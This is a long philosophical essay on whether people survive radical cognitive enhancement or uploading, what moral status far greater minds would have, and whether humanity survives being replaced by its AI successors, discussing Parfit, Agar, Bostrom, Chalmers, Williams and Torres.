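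Parfit thought that connectedness mattered more than continuity, and by his measure dilution does no harm, because every direct link still holds. Vinge's description therefore counts against the original person having gone. Vinge's third step concerns how the later mind feels about the earlier one, which doesn't decide who the later mind is. For example, a man who feels only embarrassment when he reads the diary he kept at fifteen can't deny on those grounds that he wrote it.

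### A past that no longer matters

Nicholas Agar argues in a later book on enhancement, which Danaher summarises for IEET, that a mind might keep every record of its past and still lose touch with that past. The brain stores an outline of an experience rather than a full recording, and when we remember it, we fill in the outline from what we now know and care about. Ronald Reagan, who had Alzheimer's disease, reportedly forgot in his final years that he had been president. Agar speculates that the outlines of those memories had survived, but that Reagan had lost the background knowledge he needed to fill them in.

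A greatly enhanced person would have the opposite problem. She could easily reconstruct her past but might see no reason to. Danaher was pleased to have cycled 120 kilometres on the morning he wrote his summary, but the ride would seem trivial to a successor with far greater powers. Agar's example is Anaplian, a character in Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter*, who leaves a world with sixteenth-century technology, acquires extraordinary powers, and cares less and less about who she was. Danaher points out that her people were backward and patriarchal, so she had good reasons to lose interest in them even without her new powers.

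Agar claims only that there is a risk, and it may be smaller than he thinks. A concert pianist can fondly remember the first piece she played without a mistake, even though a child could play it. A mind 145 times larger could also think about its childhood without neglecting anything else. But Agar is right that storing memories isn't enough, because a memory that will never be recalled again does little to connect a person to her past.

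Memories may also survive without the values that went with them. According to a review of *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar illustrates this with the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people in their sleep. The victims wake up with all their memories but want what the aliens want. If you expected this to happen to you tonight, it would be little comfort to know that your memories would survive.

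For this reason, Agar separates the question of whether you will still exist from the question of whether your existence will still contain what makes it worth having for you. He calls the second an *evaluative* sense of identity. Vinge's worry about kinship makes much better sense in these terms, because the woman could remain the same person for five hundred years and still end up with a life she would not have thought worth having.

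In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar doubted that posthumans would share any of our values, whereas Bostrom had expected them to go on enjoying chess and quantum physics. Bronstein (2010) sides with Agar in *Book review*, observing that few humans take great joy in picking lice out of each other's hair as apes do. This comparison suits distant descendants better than a person who grew into a posthuman mind, because that person would remember enjoying chess, while no human remembers being an ape who enjoyed picking lice.

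### The embryo and the child

In 1998, when he argued against the word "horizon", Vinge compared a child with an embryo that could have as few as four cells. He allowed that someone might call the child an enhanced embryo, and agreed that the child "encompasses" the embryo, but he thought the change was too large for the word "enhanced".

Whether the embryo and the child are the same depends on whether we mean the same organism or the same person. *Animalists* hold that each of us is a living organism and lasts as long as that organism does. On this view you were once an embryo, though perhaps not a four-cell embryo, since an embryo that young can still split into twins. On a psychological view like Parfit's, you were never an embryo, because it had no memories or intentions for you to inherit. If the animalists are right about organisms and Parfit is right about persons, the same organism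 existed throughout and a person came into existence later.

The embryo's case doesn't show that growth can turn one person into another, since there was no person at the start. The woman has a past, plans and opinions about her future, so she could lose much more than an embryo could, but she could also keep much more. If her implants worked inside a living body, she could remain the same organism even through changes that cut every psychological link with her past, whereas an upload might keep all those links without being the same organism.

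### Is it like growing up?

An infant is a fairer comparison, because it already has a mind. Bostrom uses it in his case for becoming posthuman. He first asks us to imagine that a man called Joe Bloggs gradually turns into the composer Joseph Haydn. Even if Haydn had the better life, the change might be bad for Bloggs, since he would lose his memories, his goals and his whole personality, and so might cease to exist. Someone who becomes posthuman need not lose any of these. Bostrom thinks the case for saying that she survives is strongest under these conditions:

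- the changes add to her abilities without removing any;
- they happen gradually;
- she chooses each step freely and competently;
- she can still use her old abilities from time to time;
- she keeps her memories and many of her basic desires;
- she keeps many of her relationships;
- the change fits the story she tells about her life.

Vinge's growing mind could meet most of these conditions, but the one about relationships might be hard to meet. The person's friends would have to grow as well, or accept a friend who could predict them very easily.

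Bostrom then asks whether an infant survives becoming an adult. If our standard of identity is loose enough that the infant survives, an adult should also survive an equally profound change into a posthuman. If it is so strict that the infant doesn't survive, then failing to survive in that sense can't be a disaster, because nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up.

Bostrom uses the same comparison against the bioethicist Walter Glannon, who argued that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable because memories and plans could not keep someone the same person for that long. If Glannon were right, Bostrom replies, it would also be undesirable for a small child to grow up, since adults don't remember being small children and small children don't plan decades ahead. Old people often remember their early adulthood well, and some projects could take a person centuries. Better memory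 would remove much of the difficulty.

However, the comparison covers only changes no more profound than growing up. The mind Vinge describes never stops growing, so after a few thousand years it might have gone through the equivalent of growing up a hundred times.

Agar also thinks the comparison with growing up misses what makes growing up acceptable. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), he points out that parents don't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, however well she argues for it, because they expect her adult self to know better. Most children want to grow up, so they have reason to accept that adult's authority. An adult who doesn't plan to become posthuman has no such future self to defer to. If some greater mind would regard his love for his wife, or for Jane Austen's novels, as worthless, he can ignore its opinion. Agar doesn't think being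 a posthuman or a chimpanzee is objectively inferior, only that becoming either would be imprudent for him, given what he values.

Endless growth would be awkward on this view because the woman would never have the last word about her own life, as an ordinary adult does. If she expects to keep growing, she must expect a wiser self to overrule whatever she decides, and a still wiser one to overrule that. The title of Danaher's final commentary on Agar, *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014), fits this idea.

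Agar's reply works for people whose deepest attachments are of the sort he describes. But a mathematician who would give up almost anything to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis might see growth as getting what she has always wanted. Agar says that radical enhancement would be irrational for "the vast majority of us", which allows for exceptions like her. Bostrom accepts that a man devoted to a wife who hates the idea might have good reason to stay as he is. So the two disagree mainly about how many people would gain from the change.

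### Small steps

The philosopher David Chalmers has the best argument that a person can survive very large changes if they come slowly. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), which reprints part of a 2010 paper, he imagines surgeons replacing 1 percent of a man's brain each month with silicon circuits that do exactly the same job. After a hundred months, none of the living brain is left. It is hard to believe that any single step ended the life of the man, whom Chalmers calls Dave, and if Dave is the same person from each month to the next, then he is the same person at the end as at the start.

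One could object that survival comes in degrees, so Dave slowly fades out. Chalmers finds this hard to accept, partly because the matter in everyone's brain is replaced over the years, and nobody thinks this is gradually killing us.

Unlike the growing woman's mind, though, Dave's works the same way at the end as at the beginning. Chalmers treats growth as a further question. He thinks it reasonable to say that someone survives if she overhauls her mind one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage. But small steps guarantee only continuity. The woman who loses 1 percent of herself each year also changes in small steps, and after 500 years she has hardly any direct connection to the person she was at the start.

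Agar responds to the argument from small steps by pointing out that dementia is no less worth preventing because it comes on slowly. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a gradual change must be acceptable. But it doesn't show that the person has ceased to exist, and most families of people with dementia don't believe their relative has.

The philosopher Susan Schneider is more doubtful that the person would survive. In *Artificial You* (2019), she mainly argues against *patternism*, the view that you are the pattern of your mind, whatever it runs on. Patternists like this view because it seems to let people survive uploading. But enhancement changes the pattern, so a patternist has to explain how much of it can change before you are gone. You would surely survive dropping one bad habit but not rewriting nearly everything, and any line between the two looks arbitrary. Schneider recommends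 humility about enhancement, because people who think they are improving themselves might be ending their lives.

Parfit would reply that we don't need the line. If what we care about comes in degrees, the woman can ask how much of her memory, character and affection will be left in 500 years, and get an informative answer even if "Will it be me?" has none. This works fairly well for slow growth, but it is less help to someone who is about to have her brain destroyed and is not sure the result will be conscious.

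Agar built an argument on that uncertainty, which Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, calls Searle's Wager. If John Searle is right that computers cannot think, then uploading is death, even if the machine that replaces you insists that it feels fine. Agar holds that even someone who is 80 percent sure that Searle is wrong should refuse. Suppose that the life you would keep by refusing is worth L, and a successful upload's life is worth U. On a simple expected-value calculation, uploading is the better bet when

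0.8 × U > L,

that is, when U is more than 1.25 times L. So the wager works only if uploading would improve a life by less than a quarter, or if people should give extra weight to the chance of death. Agar's reason for caution is that by the time anyone can upload, medicine may let people live for a thousand years without it, so they would have far more to lose than a patient dying of cancer today. He would let people replace the parts of the brain that process vision, but not those responsible for conscious thought. The woman can avoid the wager entirely if her living brain continues to do her thinking.

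### Copying and merging

Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and the idea of numerical identity doesn't work for such minds. Suppose that engineers upload Dave without harming his brain. Chalmers calls the biological person BioDave and the upload DigiDave. If both are identical to Dave, they must be identical to each other. But one may be eating lunch while the other is reading the news, so they aren't identical and can't both be Dave.

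One solution is that Dave survives as his *closest continuer*, whichever later being is most closely related to him. That would be BioDave, or DigiDave if BioDave had died during the procedure. This is odd, because whether DigiDave is Dave then depends on what happened to someone else. On Parfit's view, Dave is identical to neither but has what matters in survival with both, namely psychological connectedness and continuity, which Parfit called *relation R*. Unlike identity, this relation can hold between one person and two successors.

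Philosophers are divided over a simpler case, in which a machine destroys a traveller and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 38 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31 percent the view that he dies. Walker (2011) argues in *Personal Identity and Uploading* that uploading poses no harder problem of identity than the cases of bodily transfer philosophers already discuss.

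Merging reverses the problem. Suppose Ann and Ben become a single mind, Carol, who remembers both childhoods. Carol can't be identical to both, because Ann was never Ben. But she is strongly connected to each of them, and each has been diluted to about half in a single step. If a thousand people merged, each would contribute about a thousandth of the result, which is more dilution than the growing woman undergoes in 500 years. Merging can also involve loss, because Carol can keep both sets of memories, but if Ann wanted children and Ben did not, she can't act on both wishes.

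Short separations would be easier to accept. A lawyer might copy herself on Monday, send one copy to a trial and the other to learn Greek, and merge them again on Friday. She would lose hardly anything in the merger, so it would be strange to say that someone had died. After fifty years apart, either copy could reasonably refuse to merge. Relation R can account for both cases because it comes in degrees. But it doesn't settle who owns the lawyer's house while the copies are apart, and Chalmers thinks the rights of a copy remain an uncomfortable question even if survival is what matters.

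Vinge suggested that there might be rules for telling oneself from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. Under such a rule, two minds would count as one if they shared thoughts as fast as the two halves of a brain do, but as two if they could only talk. Someone could then turn one self into two by cutting the connection. The rule might settle how many selves there are at a given time, but it wouldn't settle which of them is the person who existed before the split.

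*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* points out that Parfit's approach creates a problem for people who hope to become posthuman. They usually defend uploading and similar technologies by arguing that a person is just a pattern. But they want these technologies so that they themselves will survive, and if Parfit is right, personal survival has that special importance only on the more ordinary view of identity they have given up. The dilemma is serious for anybody whose only aim is not to die. It matters less to a woman who wants someone to remember her daughter and finish her book, because if a later mind did both, she could welcome it without first establishing that it was her.

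## Would a far greater mind have human moral standing, or more?

The woman cares whether a later mind will be her. Everyone else will have to decide how to treat it, which depends less on who it is than on what they owe it. A being has *moral status* if people can owe something to that being itself. If a friend looking after your house sells your cooker, he wrongs you but not the cooker. *Death as the Cessation of an Organism and the Moral Status Alternative* quotes a similar example from the philosopher Mary Anne Warren, who used it to explain moral status. If the friend had starved your pet pig, he would have wronged the pig as well as you.

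A prisoner who asks his guards to treat him as a human being is claiming much more than a pig could claim. A mind far greater than ours might be entitled to less than the prisoner, as much, or more.

### Persons who are not human

Most later accounts rely on a distinction John Locke drew in the second edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1694). He used "man" for an animal of a certain shape, and "person" for a thinking being that can consider itself the same thinking being at different times and places. He retold a traveller's tale about an old parrot in Brazil that had answered a prince's questions sensibly. If the tale were true, Locke thought, people would call the bird a very intelligent parrot, not a man. They would also still call a creature of human shape a man even if it reasoned no better than an ordinary parrot. He treated "person" as a legal term for agents who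 can understand a law, be happy or miserable, and answer for their past actions, so the parrot in the tale could well be a person.

Immanuel Kant's rule in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) tells people to treat "humanity" always as an end and never merely as a means. By humanity he meant rational nature, the ability to choose ends and act on principles, and he held that morality binds every rational being wherever it lives. In 1755 he had suggested that more intelligent beings on Saturn might marvel at Isaac Newton as we marvel at a clever ape. Under the 1785 rule, Newton and the Saturnians would all be ends in themselves. *Analysis of the intrinsic value of life* applies the rule to synthetic biology and concludes that artificial humans with reason and personhood would have the same worth as ordinary ones.

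Warren used a similar distinction in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion* (1973). Opponents of abortion argued that it is wrong to kill innocent human beings and that a fetus is an innocent human being. She objected that "human" changes its meaning between the two premises. In the *genetic* sense, a human is a member of the species. In the *moral* sense, a human is a full member of the moral community, which she thought consists of all and only persons. She listed five marks of a person:

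- consciousness, and in particular the capacity to feel pain;
- reasoning;
- activity that the being itself initiates;
- the ability to communicate about indefinitely many topics;
- a concept of itself.

In Warren's view, a person need not have all of these traits, and the first two might be enough, but a being with none of them is not a person. She imagined a space traveller who lands among creatures utterly unlike us and must work out whether they are people or a source of food. She thought self-aware robots might one day count as people.

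So a successor could have full standing without belonging to our species. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) points out that researchers would probably test cognitive enhancement on other primates before offering it to people. If it worked well enough, the animals would gain the rights of persons, including a right against such experiments. Vinge's fictional chimpanzee, Norman Simmons, was in this position when he ran away.

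The same accounts can exclude some members of our species. In the philosopher Michael Tooley's terms, someone with acute senile dementia is an *ex-person*. Many people who would gladly include Norman in the moral community would refuse to exclude the patient.

### Loyalty to the species

Bernard Williams (2006) took their side in *The Human Prejudice*. He observed that when we hear there are human beings in a burning building, we send help without asking how well they reason. Critics such as the philosopher Peter Singer call this *speciesism* and compare it to racism. Williams replied that "it's a human being" is a perfectly good reason for us to act, because humans matter more *to us*. This doesn't imply that they matter more to the universe, since nothing matters to the universe. Anyone who would rather rely on self-awareness or rationality has to explain why those traits matter. Williams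 thought they could say only that we happen to prize those traits, or else imagine that the universe does.

Williams tested the idea by imagining visitors from space who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that strong species loyalty causes trouble, so they propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams thought the resisters would be appealing to a loyalty we already have but rarely need to mention, because no other animal can argue back. He accepted that group loyalty has often accompanied lies and violence. But if the visitors concluded that this part of the universe would be better without us, he couldn't see how people who had given up that loyalty would answer them.

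Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist at Oxford, replied in a chapter subtitled *What Do We Owe the Gods?*, where he argues that we have duties to posthumans. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) sets out Savulescu's reply in order to rebut it. Savulescu calls species membership arbitrary because it depends only on who can interbreed or on some genetic structure. He expects that we wouldn't much mind discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon rather than carbon, which suggests that we never cared about the species as such. He also points out that doctors disconnect the feeding tubes of some patients with severe brain damage, although these patients are still human.

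Grau answers that Williams meant the everyday concept of "human", as in "she's human", and not a genetic one. That concept is older than biology, and our silicon neighbours would clearly fall under it. Our customs also show a concern for human beings that doesn't depend on what they can do. The philosopher Cora Diamond pointed out, for example, that we don't eat our dead.

This answers the charge that Williams bases our loyalty on chromosomes, but it leaves the limits of that loyalty rather vague. The silicon neighbours presumably count because they have shared our lives. An upload who kept his job and his friends might count for the same reason, but a superintelligence that had never lived as anything like one of us probably would not.

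Even then, loyalty would not determine the superintelligence's moral status. A mother may pull her own child out of the sea before a stranger's without thinking that the stranger's child counts for less. Similarly, people could side with humanity and still accept that enslaving the superintelligence would be wrong. Williams himself warned that anyone who met such visitors and asked only how *we* should treat *them* would have seriously underestimated the problem.

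A superintelligence could also appeal to loyalty, just as humans can. If humans matter more to us because we are human, its own kind may matter more to it, and it would presumably be stronger than us. A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, asks why partiality should need no justification when it departs from equality. Humans facing a more powerful group would have a strong interest in asking the same question.

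### Dignity without a test

The Catholic Church also protects the patient with dementia, but for a reason other than loyalty. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence issued by two Vatican departments in January 2025, teaches that people have worth because God created them in his image, whatever their skills or achievements. An unborn child or an unconscious patient therefore has as much worth as anyone. The note treats AI as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it, and holds that AI lacks the body, the relationships and the openness to truth and goodness that belong to human understanding. On this view, making a machine more capable brings it no closer to human dignity.

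People who don't believe in God will reject the foundation. The note's view of machines also doesn't cover the woman with the implants, because she was born in the ordinary way. If dignity doesn't depend on ability, she keeps hers however strange her thoughts become, but becoming a thousand times more intelligent doesn't give her more of it.

The tradition behind the note allowed for greater minds. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas held that angels were persons with intellects far above ours, and that in most respects they resembled God more closely than people do. But he did not infer that angels may use people as people use donkeys. Being nobler than another being does not by itself entitle one to sacrifice it for one's own benefit.

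### The case for a rank above persons

Some philosophers think that a greater mind could have a higher moral status than ours, in the sense that its claims would outweigh ours. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A being's moral status rises with certain mental capacities.
2. Persons rank above other animals because they have more of those capacities.
3. A far greater mind would have far more of them than persons have.
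4. So it would rank above persons.

Intelligence need not bring feeling, but the third premise is easy to grant without noticing because "greater mind" suggests more of everything that matters. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess and, as far as anyone knows, felt nothing. Nobody has shown that a much more intelligent machine would have to feel anything. Singer holds that what ultimately matters is how well or badly things go for beings that can suffer or enjoy themselves. A view like his would rank a superintelligence that could reason about everything but feel nothing below a mouse. Kant might rank it level with us, since his rule depends on rational nature.

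Suppose, however, that the greater mind has feelings as rich as its thoughts. Allen Buchanan, the philosopher who started much of this debate in 2009, still denied that it would have higher moral status than we do. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, explains his reasoning before arguing against it. Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold, which a being meets if it can act for reasons, answer for what it does and hold others to account. How well it does these things makes no difference, so a brilliant person has no higher status than a slow-witted one. The right to vote works in much the same way, since citizens who get a vote at eighteen don't get more votes as they grow older.

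The philosopher Thomas Douglas drew a distinction that weakens this reply. Beyond a *strong* threshold, no improvement makes a difference, while beyond a *weak* one, moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. Agar's example is a language school that sorts its pupils into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. One pupil in the intermediate class may speak Spanish considerably better than another, but a pupil who improves enough will move up. The gap between the judge and the man in the dock could be moderate in this sense, so their equality is not evidence for or against a higher rank.

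Anyone who believes in a strong threshold also has to explain why a being can lose its moral standing by losing enough of a capacity, but can't gain a higher standing by acquiring more of it. Buchanan's appeal to accountability gives him a fairly good explanation. If a being earns respect through its ability to take part in giving and asking for reasons, a better reasoner is just a more skilful participant in the same practice.

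It is also hard to see what higher moral status would consist of. If nobody may sacrifice a person for the good of others, then a *post-person*, Agar's term for a being of higher status, can't have any better protection. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive disability and cognitive enhancement*, uses the possibility of enhancement to examine what makes us inviolable. As Agar reports his view, inviolability comes in degrees. It could be right, for example, to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear reactor to stop it from destroying a town.

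Suppose, using invented numbers, that it is right to sacrifice one innocent person only if this saves at least 10,000 people, and one post-person only if it saves at least a million. In an emergency that threatened 50,000 people, it could then be right to sacrifice a person but not a post-person. Douglas suggested to Agar that if the difference in status were small, it might matter only in such emergencies, so most people would never notice it.

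### Agar's fourth rank

McMahan's numbers show that a higher status is conceivable, but not what would earn it. Buchanan found the idea unconvincing for that reason. Agar thinks we should expect to be unable to say what would earn it. If it were a form of practical reasoning, anyone who really understood that reasoning could do it, at least haltingly, and so would already have the higher status. He compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof. Someone who really understands the proof can write out its key steps, not just state the result.

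That would explain why we say nothing about a higher rank, if there were one, but people can identify an ability they lack. A colour-blind man can't see the difference between a red apple and a green one, but he understands that other people can, and he can test them for it.

Agar's positive argument for a moral status above ours is inductive. He says we know of three ranks: rocks, which have no moral status; sentient animals, such as sheep and toads; and persons. Since practical reasoning could improve without limit, he argues, it would be surprising if no rank lay above ours. He considers this argument stronger than the usual one for intelligent life on other planets, which starts from a single inhabited planet.

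Three ranks may be one too many, since a status of zero is only the absence of any claim. More importantly, each step up adds a new kind of capacity, not just much more of the same one. A sheep differs from a rock because its life can go well or badly, and a person differs from a sheep because she can ask for reasons and give them. By that pattern, a fourth rank would need another new kind of capacity, so a weakly superhuman mind, which thinks as we do but a million times faster, would have the same rank as us.

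Whether a mind could have a capacity that gives it higher moral standing than a person depends partly on the dispute between David Deutsch and Thomas Nagel about the limits of understanding. If people can in time understand any explanation, as Deutsch believes, they can presumably understand any reason for acting, and it is hard to see what further capacity would give a mind higher standing. If there are reasons that people can't understand even in principle, there might be a further threshold of moral standing, though its existence wouldn't follow from that alone.

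Agar would settle the matter by deferring to the greater minds. They would know all the morally relevant facts that we know and more, so if they sincerely told us that they ranked above us, we should believe them. He accepts on similar grounds that 0.999… equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him. But he can check that claim himself, because a third is 0.333…, so three thirds are both 0.999… and 1. Nobody could offer so short a check of a claim to higher moral status, and the greater minds would be judging their own case. Clever, sincere people can also be wrong about moral status. Aristotle was exceptionally clever and presumably sincere when he argued that some people are slaves by nature.

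### Those left below

Agar opposes creating post-persons. Even assuming that they would treat ordinary people exactly as morality requires, he expects the results to be terrible for us. Emergencies that justify a sacrifice are rare, but *supreme opportunities*, in which a sacrifice would bring a great benefit, are much more common. Humans conduct painful and lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. When the research succeeds, humans with Parkinson's disease get the treatment long before any monkey does. Monkeys are useful for this research because they are our relatives, and we would be close relatives of post-persons.

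A cleverer species might also find uses for us that we can't think of. Agar recalls Kurzweil's prediction that expanding minds will turn all matter and energy into material for thought, which could include our brains and bodies. On Agar's assumptions, the post-persons would be acting rightly, so their victims could complain only about whoever created the post-persons. Since nobody has a duty to create such beings, Agar concludes that it would be wrong to risk doing so.

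Agar's argument depends on why nobody may now sacrifice a person for the benefit of others. One explanation is that she is capable of practical reason. She would still have that capacity after post-persons arrived, so they may not sacrifice her either. The other explanation is that no one involved has a higher status, which would no longer be true once post-persons existed. Agar prefers the second because people generally accept that higher beings may use lower ones. For example, we feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys to help people.

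These examples don't favour the second explanation, because neither carrots nor monkeys can reason practically in the relevant sense. The second explanation also oddly implies that a woman in a hospital would be safe from researchers who needed her body to cure another human, but not from those who needed it to cure a post-person, though nothing about her had changed. Williams makes a similar point in reply to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that if we may eat animals because they are less clever than we are, much cleverer visitors may eat us. Williams replied that a meat-eater may care how much a cow understands rather than how far it falls short of him. Anyone who thinks the experiments on monkeys are wrong will also not accept them as evidence of what is permissible.

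Even if ordinary people did lose some of their immunity, they might still come out ahead. Catholic Exchange's *Dangerous* quotes the philosopher Ingmar Persson, who thinks they would benefit in the long run from living with morally wiser post-persons who helped them avoid catastrophe. A person's risk of sacrifice in an emergency depends on how many emergencies there are and how likely each one is to claim her. If post-persons tripled the second figure but prevented nine emergencies out of ten, the risk would fall to

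3 × 0.1 = 0.3

of its former level. But this covers only emergencies. Agar is more worried about opportunities, and greater minds would probably find more of those.

The common ancestors of humans and chimpanzees could have made the same case against having us as descendants, if they had been able to understand it. Agar might well accept this, given that chimpanzees have fared badly alongside humans.

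### If nobody could understand it

A mind could be beyond our understanding without ranking above us morally, but we might not know what was good or bad for it. Until the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they thought newborns hardly felt pain. The babies' claim to relief was as strong then as it is now, but the surgeons didn't know it. Similarly, we might be unable to tell whether pausing a superintelligence for a week would rest it or injure it.

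We might also be unable to reason with a superintelligence, but it could still be a person by Buchanan's test. Two people with no common language both pass, because each can exchange reasons with somebody, and a superintelligence would pass if it could hold its own kind to account. But promises and treaties work best when each side can understand what the other is doing. The superintelligence could probably understand us well enough to hold us to account, although we could not do the same to it.

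This makes Agar's advice to defer much riskier. He allows that lower beings might notice that they suffered more than higher ones and not understand the justification, but he assumes that there would be one. The lower beings could be unable to tell a justified sacrifice from a murder, and if they had learned to defer, they wouldn't object to either.

The moral status of a mind with no single self would be hard to judge, just as the mind itself would be hard to understand. Vinge speculated that closely connected minds might not be lasting individuals, and Roden considers what that would mean for ethics. He cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who argues that our kind of subjectivity depends on having our senses and muscles in one body. A swarm of mobile processors might have radically impersonal experiences. Roden thinks such a being might be unable to experience itself as having a life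 that could go well or badly for it. It might therefore lack personal autonomy, which the political philosopher John Rawls described as the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good.

By some standards, a very intelligent being that felt nothing or had no lasting self might therefore not be a person. The main accounts disagree about these two cases.

| Account | Reasons brilliantly but feels nothing | Reasons and feels but has no lasting self |
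|---|---|---|
| Locke | Not a person, since it can't be happy or miserable | Not a person |
| Kant | Probably an end in itself | Doubtful, if nobody is there to choose ends |
| Warren | Unclear | Probably a person |
| Singer | No claims of its own | Its suffering and enjoyment count |

Even if the second being is not a person, it could have moral status. If some of its experiences were agony, there would be a reason to stop them, even if no lasting self was having them.

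Copying would make it hard to say how many beings had claims. Suppose that a superintelligence splits into 20,000 copies for a morning, and a fire threatens the computers running them. If the copies are 20,000 persons, then by the figures I invented for McMahan's view, saving them would justify sacrificing you. But if one copy escaped, the loss of the others would be small by Derek Parfit's measure, since the copies would have been apart for only a few hours.

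### Good and evil, and Good's rule

Vinge thought the new era would not fit "the classical frame of good and evil" because that frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds with only narrow channels between them. This is a reasonable point about part of ethics. Punishment, property and promises all require people who persist over time, and fairness usually means fairness between separate lives. Minds that often merged would need different rules. But agony would be just as bad for a mind with fast connections to others. Any remaining unaltered people would still be isolated minds with slow connections, and killing them would be wrong for the same reasons it is now.

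Vinge himself still judged the new era by the old standards. In his worst case, some of the minds that serve as components of greater ones are so single-mindedly dedicated that in our time they would be put in a mental hospital, and he clearly found this frightening. In his best case, the greater minds treat unaltered people kindly and may even let them appear to be the masters of "godlike slaves". If the slavery were real and the slaves were persons, Kant's rule would condemn it. Vinge also conceded that some notions of ethics would still apply.

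Roden argues that we may one day produce posthumans, so we ought to judge in advance whether this would be good. But if posthumans differed from us as much as we differ from other primates, we might be unable to judge their lives fairly, and Roden doubts that anyone could predict their morally important features before they existed. He concludes that we have an interest in making posthumans, or becoming them, so that we can evaluate them.

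This would be an alarming way to find out, since a bad result might be irreversible. Roden considers the objection that caution should come first, and replies that a strict enough rule of caution would forbid almost any decision about technology, including a decision to abandon one. A milder rule would require some evidence of danger, which he thinks would appear only when the change was already close. But people don't need to understand a posthuman's life to judge how it would affect their own. They already know, for example, that it would be bad for them if posthumans kept them in laboratories.

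The NASA version of Vinge's paper includes a rule that he attributed to I. J. Good, though he couldn't find where Good had published it: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge called the idea wonderful and paradoxical because it is so hard to say what anyone gains by following it. A person you help may help you later, but a mouse can't return a favour, and your kindness to it doesn't oblige a superintelligence to be kind to you.

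The rule gives the harder task to the party better able to do it. A person can find out what hurts a dog far more easily than a dog can find out what hurts a person. Dogs don't want everything we want, such as a vote, so the rule makes more sense if it means giving a dog's good the weight we would want a superior to give ours. It doesn't cover what we would owe the superior.

Good's rule also bears on Agar's fears, because Agar bases his forecast of what post-persons could rightly do to us on how we treat monkeys. People who would object to such treatment from a greater mind have a reason to stop inflicting it on lesser ones. Vinge thought that if humans managed to follow the rule, this might indicate how plausible such kindness is in the universe. It would be only slight evidence about a superintelligence, because we are one species and our sympathies come from an evolutionary history that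 an artificial mind might not share.

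## If such minds replaced us, would humanity have survived?

Good's rule assumes that the inferiors are still around for someone to treat well. If greater minds took over and no people remained, whether humanity had gone extinct would depend on what "humanity" means. Philosophers who write about extinction disagree about that, and three possible outcomes show how much:

- *Becoming*: over two centuries everybody chooses to become an upload, until no biological people remain.
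- *Coexistence*: superintelligences run most of the world, and a few billion ordinary people live on beside them.
- *Replacement*: an AI that people built carries on after the last person has died, either because it killed them or because they stopped having children.

### What has to survive

On the everyday view, humanity goes extinct when the last member of *Homo sapiens* dies. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, thinks it can end while humans still exist. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. In her view, humanity would have ended if a catastrophe left only one man and one woman, who could feed themselves but couldn't rebuild the population. It would also have ended if a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason, or if a tyranny or a ruined climate made every life wretched.

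The flourishing requirement is the doubtful part of her definition. If a tyranny made everyone wretched for a century and then fell, her definition would imply that humanity had gone extinct and come back, but extinct species don't come back. It seems better to say that humanity survived the century but lost most of what made its survival worth wanting.

In 2013, Nick Bostrom defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", because he saw no reason to suppose that the biological category of species matches what we ought to value. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), uses the word for human beings because they are the only creatures we know of that respond to moral reasons, and he wants it to cover any "new kinds of moral agents" we give rise to as well. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), count as human any descendants whose moral status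 is at least comparable to ours, even if they are not biological.

| What must survive | Becoming | Coexistence | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | Extinct | Survives | Extinct |
| Earth-originating intelligent life (Bostrom) | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Moral agents, including new kinds we give rise to (Ord) | Survives if uploads respond to moral reasons | Survives | Survives if the AI does |
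| Our species or descendants of comparable moral status (Greaves and MacAskill) | Survives if uploads have that status | Survives | Survives if the AI is a descendant and has that status |
| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing (Finneron-Burns) | Ended | Survives if the people flourish | Ended |

The philosopher Émile Torres (2025) points out in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that a superintelligence built by people could kill everyone and take our place without causing "human extinction" as Bostrom defines it, because the superintelligence would be intelligent and would come from Earth.

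Bostrom never treated extinction as the only disaster. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he defined an existential risk as one that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A machine that killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with park benches would not have annihilated such life, since the machine itself would count, but it would have drastically curtailed that life's potential. However, Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, points out that the 2002 paper defines the term in more than one way. Elsewhere in it, Bostrom writes of threats that "could cause our extinction". If "our" refers to the species, the risk of being replaced even by wise and happy machines would count as existential.

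In an article for Salon (2023), Torres called it *terminal* extinction if our species dies out forever, *final* extinction if it also leaves no successors, and *normative* extinction if it has successors but they lack some important attribute or capacity, such as consciousness. Becoming and replacement are both terminal but not final. Whether either would also be normative depends on what the successors are like and what one thinks they should be like.

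Without such distinctions, people can easily think they agree when they don't. Torres (2025) points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that two people may both want to prevent human extinction even though one hopes to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other hopes to replace it.

### Dying out and being gone

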